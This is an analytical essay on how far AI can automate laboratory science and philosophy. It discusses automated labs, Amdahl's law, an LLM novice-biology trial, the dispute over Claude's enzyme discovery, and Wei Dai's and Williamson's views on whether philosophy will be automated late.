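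Physical experiments usually still need people, but some laboratories have automated most of the work. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses AI agents and robotic arms to plan and run DNA experiments from a single typed instruction. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), people only restock the chemicals and service the machines. In tests, AutoDNA stored a quotation in DNA and recovered it exactly, and confirmed a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected. Because the right answers were known, these were good tests of whether the laboratory works, but they were not discoveries.

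AI is often most useful in analysis, where it can be faster than any person. Krenn and Champion describe, for example, algorithms that work out where in the sky two neutron stars are about to merge, using gravitational waves that arrive before the merger. Astronomers could then point their telescopes there in time to see it.

Interpretation is harder. Krenn and his colleagues could calculate that the new gravitational-wave detectors should work, but after half a year they still did not understand why. They had more success in quantum optics, with help from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can see roughly what their theory implies without calculating it exactly. Krenn's group therefore built Theseus, a program that represents quantum experiments as simple graphs. They understood one of its solutions immediately and could extend it to more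 complicated cases.

A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connects most of these steps. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how the system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and combined them with laboratory measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. A language model then planned experiments, robots did most of the handling, and the system used the results to refine its next questions. One finding was that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. But the researchers set the limits of the search and chose only five of the 16 amino acids for testing.

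### How experiments limit the speed-up

Anthropic's staff might work twelve times as fast on some tasks while the company as a whole went only twice as fast, and the same limit applies to a laboratory. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, expresses it as a formula. If f is the share of the work that AI accelerates and k is the factor by which it accelerates that share, then

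speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a two-year project in cell biology consists of a year of reading, planning and analysis and a year of growing and treating cells. Even if AI did the reading, planning and analysis instantly, the cells would still take a year, so the project could go at most twice as fast. If AI instead made nine-tenths of the work 100 times faster, the project would take 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109, of the original time, a speed-up of about 9.2 times.

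| Share of work accelerated | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When half the work is physical, replacing a good AI with a far better one barely speeds up research. Reducing the share of the work that must be done in a lab speeds it up much more.

The formula assumes that the amount of physical work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. If a better hypothesis lets a biologist find the answer in five experiments instead of ten, the bench work takes half as long. AI could therefore speed up the physical half of the project without doing any of the bench work, though it would need good judgement about which experiments to skip.

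Automated laboratories speed up the physical part directly. Freedom Bunker reports that AutoDNA was 3.2 times faster when running several procedures at once. If robots did the physical half of the cell-biology project 3.2 times as fast, and AI did the other half 100 times as fast, the whole project would go about 6.2 times as fast, compared with 1.98 times if only the AI half sped up.

But robots mostly save handling time, and many experiments consist largely of waiting. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS, an automated laboratory for light-emitting materials, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. It could work this fast because the reactions take place in tiny flowing droplets and instruments measure the products automatically. A trial of whether a drug prevents relapses over five years takes at least five years, no matter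 how many robots are used. Running a thousand such trials at once would produce more results, but researchers couldn't use them to plan the next trial any sooner.

Reliability is another problem. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, asks whether scientists can trust robots that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer treatment. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a growing backlog of untested materials, because algorithms propose them faster than laboratories can test them.

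Simulation can remove the physical work when scientists know the equations or have enough data. Krenn's system could search for better detectors without building any because software can calculate how sensitive a design would be. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can spare biologists many measurements, but it learned from data that scientists had collected over decades. Nobody has a comparable model of how a whole human body responds to a new drug, and biologists would probably have to do many of the slow experiments it was supposed to replace in order to build one.

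### Can a model teach laboratory skills?

If robots are not good enough, a language model might be able to tell inexperienced people what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other only the internet.

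The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), which is not a meaningful difference.

This result may not show that people can't learn laboratory skills from text, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because it depends on practised hands and eyes, but 68.8 per cent of people with a model and 55.3 per cent of those without managed it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Assembling DNA went worse, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A computer should be able to get these right, and newer models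 may do so.

The trial could also easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial tested novices with mid-2025 models, so it is poor evidence about how much a trained biologist can do with a 2026 model.

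### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the discovery, which was the first result from Anthropic's biology research group. Anthropic had formed the group that spring and set up a laboratory near San Francisco.

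The scientists told Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a series of repeated stretches of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside one of these genes and the gene for an unknown protein.

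Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why ordinary software could have missed this. It sorts genes by features that people specify in advance and ignores anything else odd about them. Records of the agent's work show that it examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes, so the claim of novelty concerned the repeats and the extra protein.

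Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They put the repeated DNA into the bacterium *E. coli* and confirmed that it produced small RNA molecules. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules. Nobody knows what the system is for. Anthropic compares it to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, because of the pattern of repeats, but nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

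A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that the finding matched his team's research, which the team had been sharing with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He says he first found these enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the group identified the RNA using the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic later used. Mestre had not published the work, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude.

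Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says that he suspects Claude may have used his work but has no proof, and that the system is nothing like CRISPR. He thinks another explanation is more likely, and suggests in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Anthropic's scientists supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

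If Claude had learned the result from Mestre's drafts, the case would be weak evidence of its ability to make discoveries. The records make it less likely that Claude simply copied the result, but it could still have learned from the drafts which kinds of repeats deserve attention. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model that finished training before Mestre shared his work, although such an old model might be too weak to do it. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude noticed something that nobody had told it to look for, which is an important part of research. Even then, people chose the family of enzymes, reviewed the agent's report and did the experiments.

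### Do people have to frame the world for AI?

The enzyme case is a good test of Buccella's (2026) view that AI cannot automate science. In *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, she argues that AI models don't learn directly from the world, because people must first choose and prepare the data that describe it. AlphaFold succeeded because researchers already knew a great deal about proteins. She concludes that AlphaFold provides no new knowledge by itself and only lets researchers analyse existing information more efficiently.

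Mestre's account supports her. He told the Anadolu Agency, in an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), that Claude worked on a very narrow biological problem and that experts had already computed the data it analysed. But the people who prepared the database had not marked the repeats as important, so a prepared description of the world can contain facts that its preparers missed.

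The automated laboratories are harder for Buccella to explain. People gave the Chalmers system its 60,000 facts about yeast, but its robots then grew yeast and measured what happened, so the system received information that no person had yet described. People chose the instruments and what to measure, but a young biologist also inherits instruments, concepts and data from other people, and we still accept that she can do science. Buccella's argument shows that AI depends on work scientists have already done, but it would need a further step to show that AI will always need them to continue that work.

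That step might be the claim that only people can tell when a whole way of describing the world is wrong. This is the most promising version of her argument. None of the systems above has replaced the basic concepts of its field, as plate tectonics did in geology, but most human scientists never do so either.

Krenn and Champion are more hopeful. They ask ten questions about autonomous science, many of which concern whether researchers can turn ideas such as curiosity, surprise and creativity into something a computer can measure and pursue. An obvious measure can reward the wrong thing. For example, any particular pattern of static on an untuned television is extremely improbable, so a program that looked for improbable data might record static forever. A better measure, called Bayesian surprise, is how much an observation changes the program's beliefs. By this measure, static is no longer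 surprising once the program has learned that it is random.

IBM used this measure in Chef Watson, a program that looked for surprising recipes that were likely to taste good. Chefs confirmed that it had found some. A chef can taste a dish in minutes, but biologists may need years to find out whether a surprising hypothesis was useful.

Krenn and Champion think that answering questions like these is essential to autonomous science. The enzyme search gives some reason to doubt this, because the agents received no definition of "interesting" and still found something that outside biologists consider worth studying. Scientists also judge what is interesting without being able to define the word. But one success out of 20 selected candidates is weak evidence of good judgement unless Anthropic also shows how many of the others were worthless.

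Even if artificial scientists succeed, Krenn and Champion expect people to set the broad directions of research and allocate its resources, because these decisions also depend on ethics and what society needs. If they are right, science will keep producing philosophical questions after machines take over the experiments.

### What this does to the order

Machines may surpass people in some parts of natural science sooner than in others. Theoretical physics and other work that needs only equations and computers could be automated soon after mathematics, and such work can move very quickly. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That took only computers, whereas a biologist who wants to improve an experiment on mice usually has to run it again.

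Laboratory science could take much longer. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says that biology will eventually need a robot that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that robotics isn't close to producing one. Before such a robot exists, machines might still surpass the leading biologists at advancing the field by choosing and interpreting all the experiments while human technicians carry them out. Machines would not have taken over the whole occupation, and the speed of the technicians and the cells would limit their progress.

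Philosophers rarely need experiments, so machines could surpass them before surpassing laboratory biologists, even if theoretical physicists come first. Suppose, for illustration, that machines surpass theoretical physicists in 2029 and philosophers in 2035, but that robots can't replace a good laboratory technician until 2040. Philosophy would then come between theoretical physics and laboratory biology. If machines didn't surpass philosophers until 2050, philosophy would come after both.

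## The case that philosophy will come late

Wei Dai has made the most sustained case that machines will surpass people in philosophy later than in science. He writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy and long-horizon strategy". He argues that training needs either a great deal of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, that philosophy offers little of either, and that people understand philosophy too poorly to make up for the lack. He gives his reasons in posts from 2019 and 2024. In June 2026, he and Forethought discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

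He doesn't claim to know that philosophy will come late. When a reader asked in 2024 how hard philosophy would be to automate compared with other work, he answered, "I'm pretty uncertain, and that uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk." A modest chance of a lag is enough to justify his worry, but not enough to support a forecast that philosophy will come late.

### Questions without a method

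In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. A mathematician who can't prove a conjecture still knows what a proof would look like, but someone who wonders whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person doesn't know what would settle the question.

Philosophy is slow, so people have mostly used it to find faster methods. Philosophers worked out how to do science rather than answering questions about nature one by one. They similarly developed logic for mathematics and decision theory for making choices. Nobody has yet found such a method for philosophy itself.

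A comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* points out that mathematics has formal logic and set theory, which make explicit what mathematicians may assume and which steps they may take. Science has Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next observation by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. A program ten bits shorter than its rival therefore gets 1,024 times the weight, which is a precise version of the scientist's preference for simple theories.

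No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would have to work through every program. Wei Dai admits that Solomonoff induction and set theory are far from perfect, but he knows of nothing remotely like them for philosophy. Williamson believes philosophy is just another science. Wei Dai asks why, in that case, people understand its nature so much less well. In an earlier remark quoted in the same post, he said it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for science and philosophy.

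AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes definitions of philosophy and wisdom and a tentative formalisation. It treats the lack of a formalisation as the main obstacle to automating them. But no proposal is nearly as widely accepted as set theory is in mathematics. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by how long people have worked on comparable subjects such as the philosophy of mathematics.

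It is less clear how much the lack of a formal theory would slow a machine down. Lean can check mathematical proofs only because logicians worked out what a valid step is. Scientists get no such help from Solomonoff induction. AlphaFold didn't need it, and computers learned to recognise cats in photographs although nobody could write down how people do it. A machine can evidently learn a skill that people can't describe, as long as it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. So the missing theory matters mainly because, without it, people can't easily tell whether a machine has learned to do philosophy or only to produce something that resembles it.

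Wei Dai's definition could also make his conclusion true by definition. Physics and psychology both belonged to philosophy until people found good ways to study their questions. If a machine found a reliable way to answer questions about consciousness, people might give that subject a new name too, and go on saying that machines can't do philosophy. To avoid this, forecasters should list the questions now and keep each one on the list even if somebody finds a method for answering it.

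Machines might then answer some of the questions on the list early. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* predicts that advanced AI will be relatively bad at most kinds of philosophy because philosophy is hard to train for, but makes an exception for proofs. A model might prove, for example, that several attractive moral principles contradict one another. Philosophers could check the proof like any other, though they would still have to decide which principle to give up.

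Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur, raises a more basic objection in his reply to Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). He complains that the idea of metaphilosophy is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it. He suspects that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. If so, machines could not be late in learning the right way, and the only question would be whether people liked their philosophy. Wei Dai accepts this possibility and wishes more people would study it.

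Leahy also thinks that people reason badly without regular contact with reality. He expected to clear up more of his philosophical confusions by building a company than by thinking in isolation. If he is right, AI agents that run businesses might become better philosophers by doing so. Wei Dai asked him which philosophical questions building a company would clarify, and Leahy's main examples were practical decisions and his own values. Running a business seems unlikely to help anyone find out whether insects matter morally.

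### Debates with no fixed end

A valid proof ends a mathematical dispute, and Wei Dai compares this to NP, a class of problems in computer science. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a positive answer, however long the evidence takes to find. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether a large sudoku has a solution. Another is whether a given statement has a formal proof of fewer than a thousand lines, because a computer can easily check a proof of that length.

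Philosophical arguments seem to have a different structure. An argument succeeds only if it survives every objection, and an objection counts only if it survives every reply. Written out, the claim that a thesis is defensible looks like this:

there is an argument A such that, for every objection B, there is a reply C such that, for every further objection D, there is a reply E, and so on.

If there are ten things worth saying at each turn, a two-turn debate can go a hundred ways, and a ten-turn debate can go ten billion. Computer scientists have classes for problems with a fixed number of such turns, which together form the "polynomial hierarchy". Wei Dai suggests that perhaps no fixed number of turns would be enough for philosophy.

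Chess has the same structure, since a move is best only if it leaves a good answer to every reply, and so on to the end of the game. Even someone who is told the best move therefore can't easily confirm that it is the best. Fraenkel (2006) discusses the proof that chess on an n × n board is "Exptime-complete", which implies that the time needed to play it perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board.

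There is no such proof for philosophy, because nobody has defined a philosophical problem precisely enough to classify it. Fraenkel also gives a reason for caution, showing that the number of possible moves can't be what makes chess hard, though people often say it is. In the game of nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, yet anyone can learn to play it perfectly by writing the size of each heap in binary and always leaving an even number of ones in every column. A philosophical debate might similarly look endless until someone finds a comparable method.

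One commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 post argues that the job of philosophy is to find methods of this kind, so philosophy needn't be as hard as its hardest problem.

The comparison with chess also poses a problem for Wei Dai's argument. Computers surpassed every human player even though none of them can prove that its first move is the best one. It helped that every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. A philosophical debate usually ends because the participants run out of time or interest, so the lack of a final result is a bigger obstacle to training than the number of possible objections.

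### Checking an answer afterwards

Other critics reply that in any field, checking a correct answer should be far easier than finding it. Scientists had to send a space probe to photograph the moons of Neptune up close, but astronomers can now use telescopes and calculations to confirm much of what it found. If philosophy works like this, people could follow and check a machine's answers even if they would never have thought of them.

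Part of philosophy does work like this. For a long time, many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples. In a similar case, a woman glances at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time. A reader can understand the problem in a minute, though philosophers took centuries to see it.

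But although this kind of checking can refute a definition with a single counterexample, a thousand failed attempts to find one don't prove that the definition is right. Machines might therefore become better than philosophers at finding counterexamples well before they can build theories that deserve to last. Even a counterexample works only if people react to it as expected, and a computer can't refute a philosopher who thinks the woman does know the time.

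Wei Dai uses an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to describe the other direction. An ordinary program prints its answer and stops, but Schmidhuber's "general Turing machine" can go back and edit its answer. It counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops editing and the last version is correct, even if it never indicates that it has finished.

Suppose such a machine has to find out whether a program will ever stop. It can write "never stops", start the program, and change its answer to "stops" if the program stops. The machine will end up with the right answer after at most one correction. But a person who reads "never stops" after ten years can't tell whether that answer is final, because the program might still stop tomorrow. Wei Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this, because people can always change their minds when a new argument turns up. A philosopher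 in 1950 couldn't have known that the accepted definition of knowledge would soon be challenged.

Scientists change their minds too. Another commenter argues that physicists are better than philosophers at reaching a temporary consensus, but that this helps only if the consensus is correct. Still, scientists can find measurable errors in a theory before they have a better one. Astronomers knew decades before Einstein's theory of gravity that Mercury's orbit was drifting by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. A slightly wrong moral theory doesn't produce a measurable error like this. If a developer rewards a model for agreeing with the philosophy of 2026, the model may learn an answer that philosophers will later revise.

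### How much philosophers disagree

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), the best-known account of how rarely these debates end, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that philosophers have not converged much on the truth about the big questions of their field, though he accepts that they have made many other kinds of progress. Mathematicians, by contrast, have settled much of the list of 23 problems that David Hilbert drew up in 1900, and it is hard to think of a comparable list in philosophy with a similar record. Chalmers observes that philosophical arguments usually lead to more sophisticated disagreement rather than agreement, because opponents can nearly always find a premise to reject without giving up much.

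In 2020 Chalmers and David Bourget repeated their survey of professional philosophers, with 1,785 respondents and 100 questions. About 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, the view that the mind is entirely physical, while 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards rejecting it. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26 per cent towards the view that there are none. Philosophers agree more on some questions, and about 80 per cent accept that there is an external world and that people can know about it, but few people need AI to help them answer that question.

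One of the most evenly divided questions was Newcomb's problem, which belongs to decision theory. A very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of someone. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the person would take only the second box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the person would take both. If the predictor is right with probability p, the average winnings are

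- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box gives the higher average payoff when p is above 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, it averages $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. Defenders of taking both boxes reply that the money is already in place, so whatever the second box contains, a person who takes both will have $1,000 more than if they had taken only one. In the survey, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

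In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai argues that people often can't recognise good philosophy, and cites as evidence how many professional philosophers favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This assumes that taking one box is correct, which is what those philosophers dispute. The disagreement better supports his claim about endless debate, because it has lasted more than fifty years even though both sides agree on the rules, the arithmetic and who ends up richer. In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, one person is amazed that anyone could admit that people who take one box get richer and still want both. Another points out that this fact is practically part of the problem, so nobody who takes both boxes can have overlooked it.

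Disagreement on this scale would make it very hard to train a model on philosophers' verdicts. Of the philosophers who chose a side, about 56 per cent chose both boxes. By the earlier calculation for unreliable judges, a developer would need roughly 300 independent votes just to establish which answer was more popular, and that answer might still be wrong.

However, philosophers may agree more about the quality of arguments than about conclusions. A teacher can give a top mark to an essay in favour of taking one box in Newcomb's problem while believing that people should take both. The survey asked about positions, so it can't measure this kind of agreement. If philosophers largely agree about quality, a developer could train a model by rewarding good arguments without knowing which conclusions are right. The model might then argue very well for both sides of Newcomb's problem but be no better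 than philosophers at choosing between them.

### Learning philosophy from texts

Wei Dai's 2019 post also explains why he doubts that a model could learn philosophy by imitating philosophers. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

1. proposing new ideas, arguments and objections;
2. evaluating the existing ones;
3. changing, in response to them, some hidden state that affects how one does the other two.

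A student who reads Gettier's paper may become suspicious of neat definitions in general, including those of art or harm, and start looking for counterexamples sooner. Her later essays would reflect this change without describing it, and she might not notice it herself.

Wei Dai thinks machine learning might capture the evaluation of arguments reasonably well. Developers might then be tempted to search for the arguments that the trained evaluator rates most highly, much as they do when they train a language model against a reward model. He gives this some chance of working, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts is safe, especially in the long run. An evaluator trained on everything philosophers wrote before 1963, with no way to change its standards, might keep rating the old definition of knowledge highly forever.

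Learning to propose ideas is hard because there are few examples. Philosophers publish thousands of papers a year, but very few contain an idea as new as Gettier's, and a published paper rarely includes the many ideas its author tried first. Nobody can observe the hidden state, so a model can learn only from what philosophers write, and two people with very different ways of thinking might write similar papers until a new kind of problem comes up.

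Part of this now looks too pessimistic, because a language model has to learn much that a text doesn't state, including how its author tends to think, to predict how the text will continue. Mathematicians also leave their hunches and failed attempts out of their papers, and machines have learned to find proofs anyway. They didn't have to reconstruct the mathematicians' hidden states, because they could make millions of attempts of their own and learn from the ones that passed a proof checker. A model could develop its own way of doing philosophy too, but the missing data is so serious there because philosophy has no such checker to separate good ways from bad ones.

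A commenter on the 2019 post suggests that human judgement could take the verifier's place. Developers would build a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. If the models kept accepting each other's conclusions as they improved, people would have some reason to trust them.

Wei Dai replies that people could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. The models could get whole classes of philosophical problems wrong that nobody has discovered yet. A philosopher in 1800, for example, would hardly have thought of testing a theory of personal identity on a program that runs on a thousand computers at once. Agreement between the models would be only mildly reassuring, because they could all share a mistake. But human philosophers don't know about the undiscovered problems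 either. Dai's reply is a good reason not to trust a machine's philosophy completely, but a machine with this weakness could still be better than the best human philosophers.

Another commenter thinks philosophy will be even harder to automate than Wei Dai expects. The commenter argues that people could walk long before they could program a robot to walk, so they will probably have to solve many particular philosophical problems before they can automate philosophy. Wei Dai doesn't find the comparison very convincing, because he thinks people already know how to do philosophy the way they know how to walk, but do it very slowly.

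### Bad hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai compares AI doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands. The generators of the time could produce beautiful landscapes, but they often drew people with six fingers or two thumbs on one hand. He lists several explanations people had given, such as the huge number of poses a hand can take and the fact that most hands in the training pictures are tiny and blurred, and asks which also apply to philosophy. The table sets out his comparison.

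| Condition | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples in the training data | Scarce | Scarce |
| Unhelpful examples | Many small, blurred hands | Many texts labelled "philosophy" |
| Making more good examples | Easy: photograph more hands | Hard |
| Understanding of the principles | Good: anatomy is no mystery | Poor |
| Recognising success | Easy: anyone can see a sixth finger | Hard |

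Philosophy shares the conditions that made hands difficult for a while, but lacks the ones that later made the problem easy to fix.

Several readers doubted that hands were a special weakness. One suggested that the landscapes might be just as wrong, and that people don't notice a misshapen hill. Wei Dai answered that no human artist who could paint landscapes that well would get the number of fingers wrong, so the machine's skills were at least unevenly developed compared with a person's. If the reader was right, though, the comparison is more worrying, because most people can't spot a bad argument as easily as a sixth finger. A model's philosophy could have faults as bad as those early hands and draw few complaints.

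Another reader asked Wei Dai to separate two kinds of shortage. Good examples of philosophy might exist but be hard to find among the bad ones, or people might be unable to tell which examples are good. A company could solve the first problem by paying philosophers to select texts, but money would help much less with the second. Wei Dai replied that he gives some probability to each.

He later added that image generators had become much better at hands. But in 2025 he showed four leading models a picture with eight fingers in total and asked how many there were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and GPT-4o answered twelve. Two hands usually have ten fingers, so three of the models may have given the usual answer instead of one based on the picture. A model could make the same mistake in philosophy by giving the standard verdict on a famous thought experiment after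 someone has changed an important detail. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the test doesn't show what current ones can do.

The improvement in hands is what we would expect from Wei Dai's comparison, because developers had everything they needed to fix them. It is little evidence about philosophy, where he thinks developers lack what they need.

### A special case of a larger problem

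In the most detailed reply to the 2024 post, a commenter asks why philosophical skill shouldn't arrive by default. A model could learn from the existing literature, and human judges could reward its better answers. The worry that people would reward philosophy that only looks good applies to other difficult work too. A model might, for instance, recommend an economic policy that looks sensible but does great harm. The commenter therefore thinks researchers should work on the general problem of how to reward work that is hard to evaluate, of which philosophy is only one case.

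Wei Dai answers that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, whereas some philosophical mistakes might be permanent. That is a reason to care more about philosophy, but it doesn't show that philosophy is harder to automate than economic policy. A better answer would be that a bad policy eventually has visible results. Economists can see that a recession happened, even though they may argue for years about what caused it.

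Even if the commenter is right, philosophy could still lag behind mathematics. If philosophy is one of many kinds of work that are hard to evaluate, AI could be late to master all of them. Wei Dai expects AI to be bad at long-term strategy for similar reasons. But the objection does change how philosophy might catch up. Companies have much stronger reasons to want good judgement in management and law than in metaphysics, and a technique they develop for those fields might also work in philosophy.

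Another reader hopes to avoid the difficulty by turning philosophical questions into scientific ones. When scientists find a way to study such a question, he argues, the answer is often one no philosopher had considered. Researchers can already look inside language models, which might help with old questions about how minds work. Wei Dai agreed that this could lead to progress and asked which questions it might answer. The reader replied that he had no idea, but expected the answer to be stranger than he could imagine. Even if his plan worked, philosophy would still come later, because machines would have to do the science first.

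## The case that philosophy will keep pace

Wei Dai's argument depends on philosophy being unlike the sciences. Timothy Williamson, who held Oxford's chair of logic for 23 years, calls himself an anti-exceptionalist about philosophy in Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*. He thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, whatever makes machines good at science might make them good at philosophy at about the same time.

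### One science among many

In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the centenary of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Williamson groups philosophy with mathematics and history as a science in the broad sense, meaning a systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. The narrow sense covers the natural sciences, with their experiments and measuring instruments. He once told a hard-line opponent that anyone who wants to know what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg should ask a historian rather than a physicist. The man replied that history isn't a source of knowledge, but he didn't know what to say about mathematics.

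He admits that this sense of "science" isn't very demanding. His claim about method is more controversial. Some philosophers would say that a special faculty of intuition tells them that the woman with the stopped clock doesn't know the time. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, Williamson (2007) argues that such intuitions are simply judgements, made with the same abilities people use outside philosophy. Someone who thinks "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" is also judging an imaginary case. He thinks philosophical judgements are moderately reliable because ordinary judgements are.

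Philosophers then choose the theory that best explains their evidence, as scientists do, and sometimes correct the judgements they started with. When Liu, Wen and Ren (2026), in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, asked Williamson how this works, he gave an example from physics. An object whirled in a circle and released flies off in a straight line, though many people expect it to keep curving. Physicists began with everyday judgements about motion and had to give up some of them. He says that in philosophy, too, nobody knows in advance which judgements will have to be given up.

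He also thinks that philosophers make more progress than they realise, because they compare their work with an imaginary science that keeps discovering exceptionless laws. Sunday-Grève and Williamson (2022), in *Philosophy and Common Sense 3*, discuss his alternative view that much scientific progress consists of better models. Such a model is a simplified, usually mathematical, description of something too messy to study directly. For example, biologists who want to know why so many species have two sexes have few species with three to study, so they build models of imaginary ones.

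Philosophers who study knowledge and belief use a lottery in the same way. Suppose 10,000 people each hold one ticket and exactly one will win, so each ticket has a 99.99 per cent chance of losing. If that makes it reasonable to believe that a ticket will lose, it is reasonable to believe this of every ticket, although everyone knows that one will win. The model leaves out a lot (real buyers rarely know how many tickets there are), but it exposes a problem with the idea that a high probability is enough to make a belief reasonable.

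### From shared methods to shared machines

Neither the book nor the lecture is about AI. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, concludes that an AI able to use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy, because the methods overlap so much. The post also relies on Williamson's view that philosophy advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than through rare flashes of genius. If so, many copies of an AI could work on small philosophical problems at once, as they could in science. The post still says, without much confidence, that Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

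Even if Williamson is entirely right about philosophy, machines may master it later than other sciences. Mathematics and laboratory biology are both sciences, yet machines have proved famous theorems while most biology still needs human hands. Some science has to be mastered last, and it could be philosophy without philosophy being exceptional. To conclude that philosophy will keep pace with mathematics in particular, one would have to show that it shares the features that make machines good at mathematics.

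Williamson's account partly supports the sceptics on that point, because he says that experiments and observation are not particularly useful in philosophy. A physicist and a philosopher may both prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, but a later measurement can show that the physicist chose badly. Training depends on results of that kind, so a developer may be able to train a model much better for one field than for another, even if both use the same style of reasoning. Mathematicians don't need experiments because they have proofs, but philosophers have proofs for only some of their questions.

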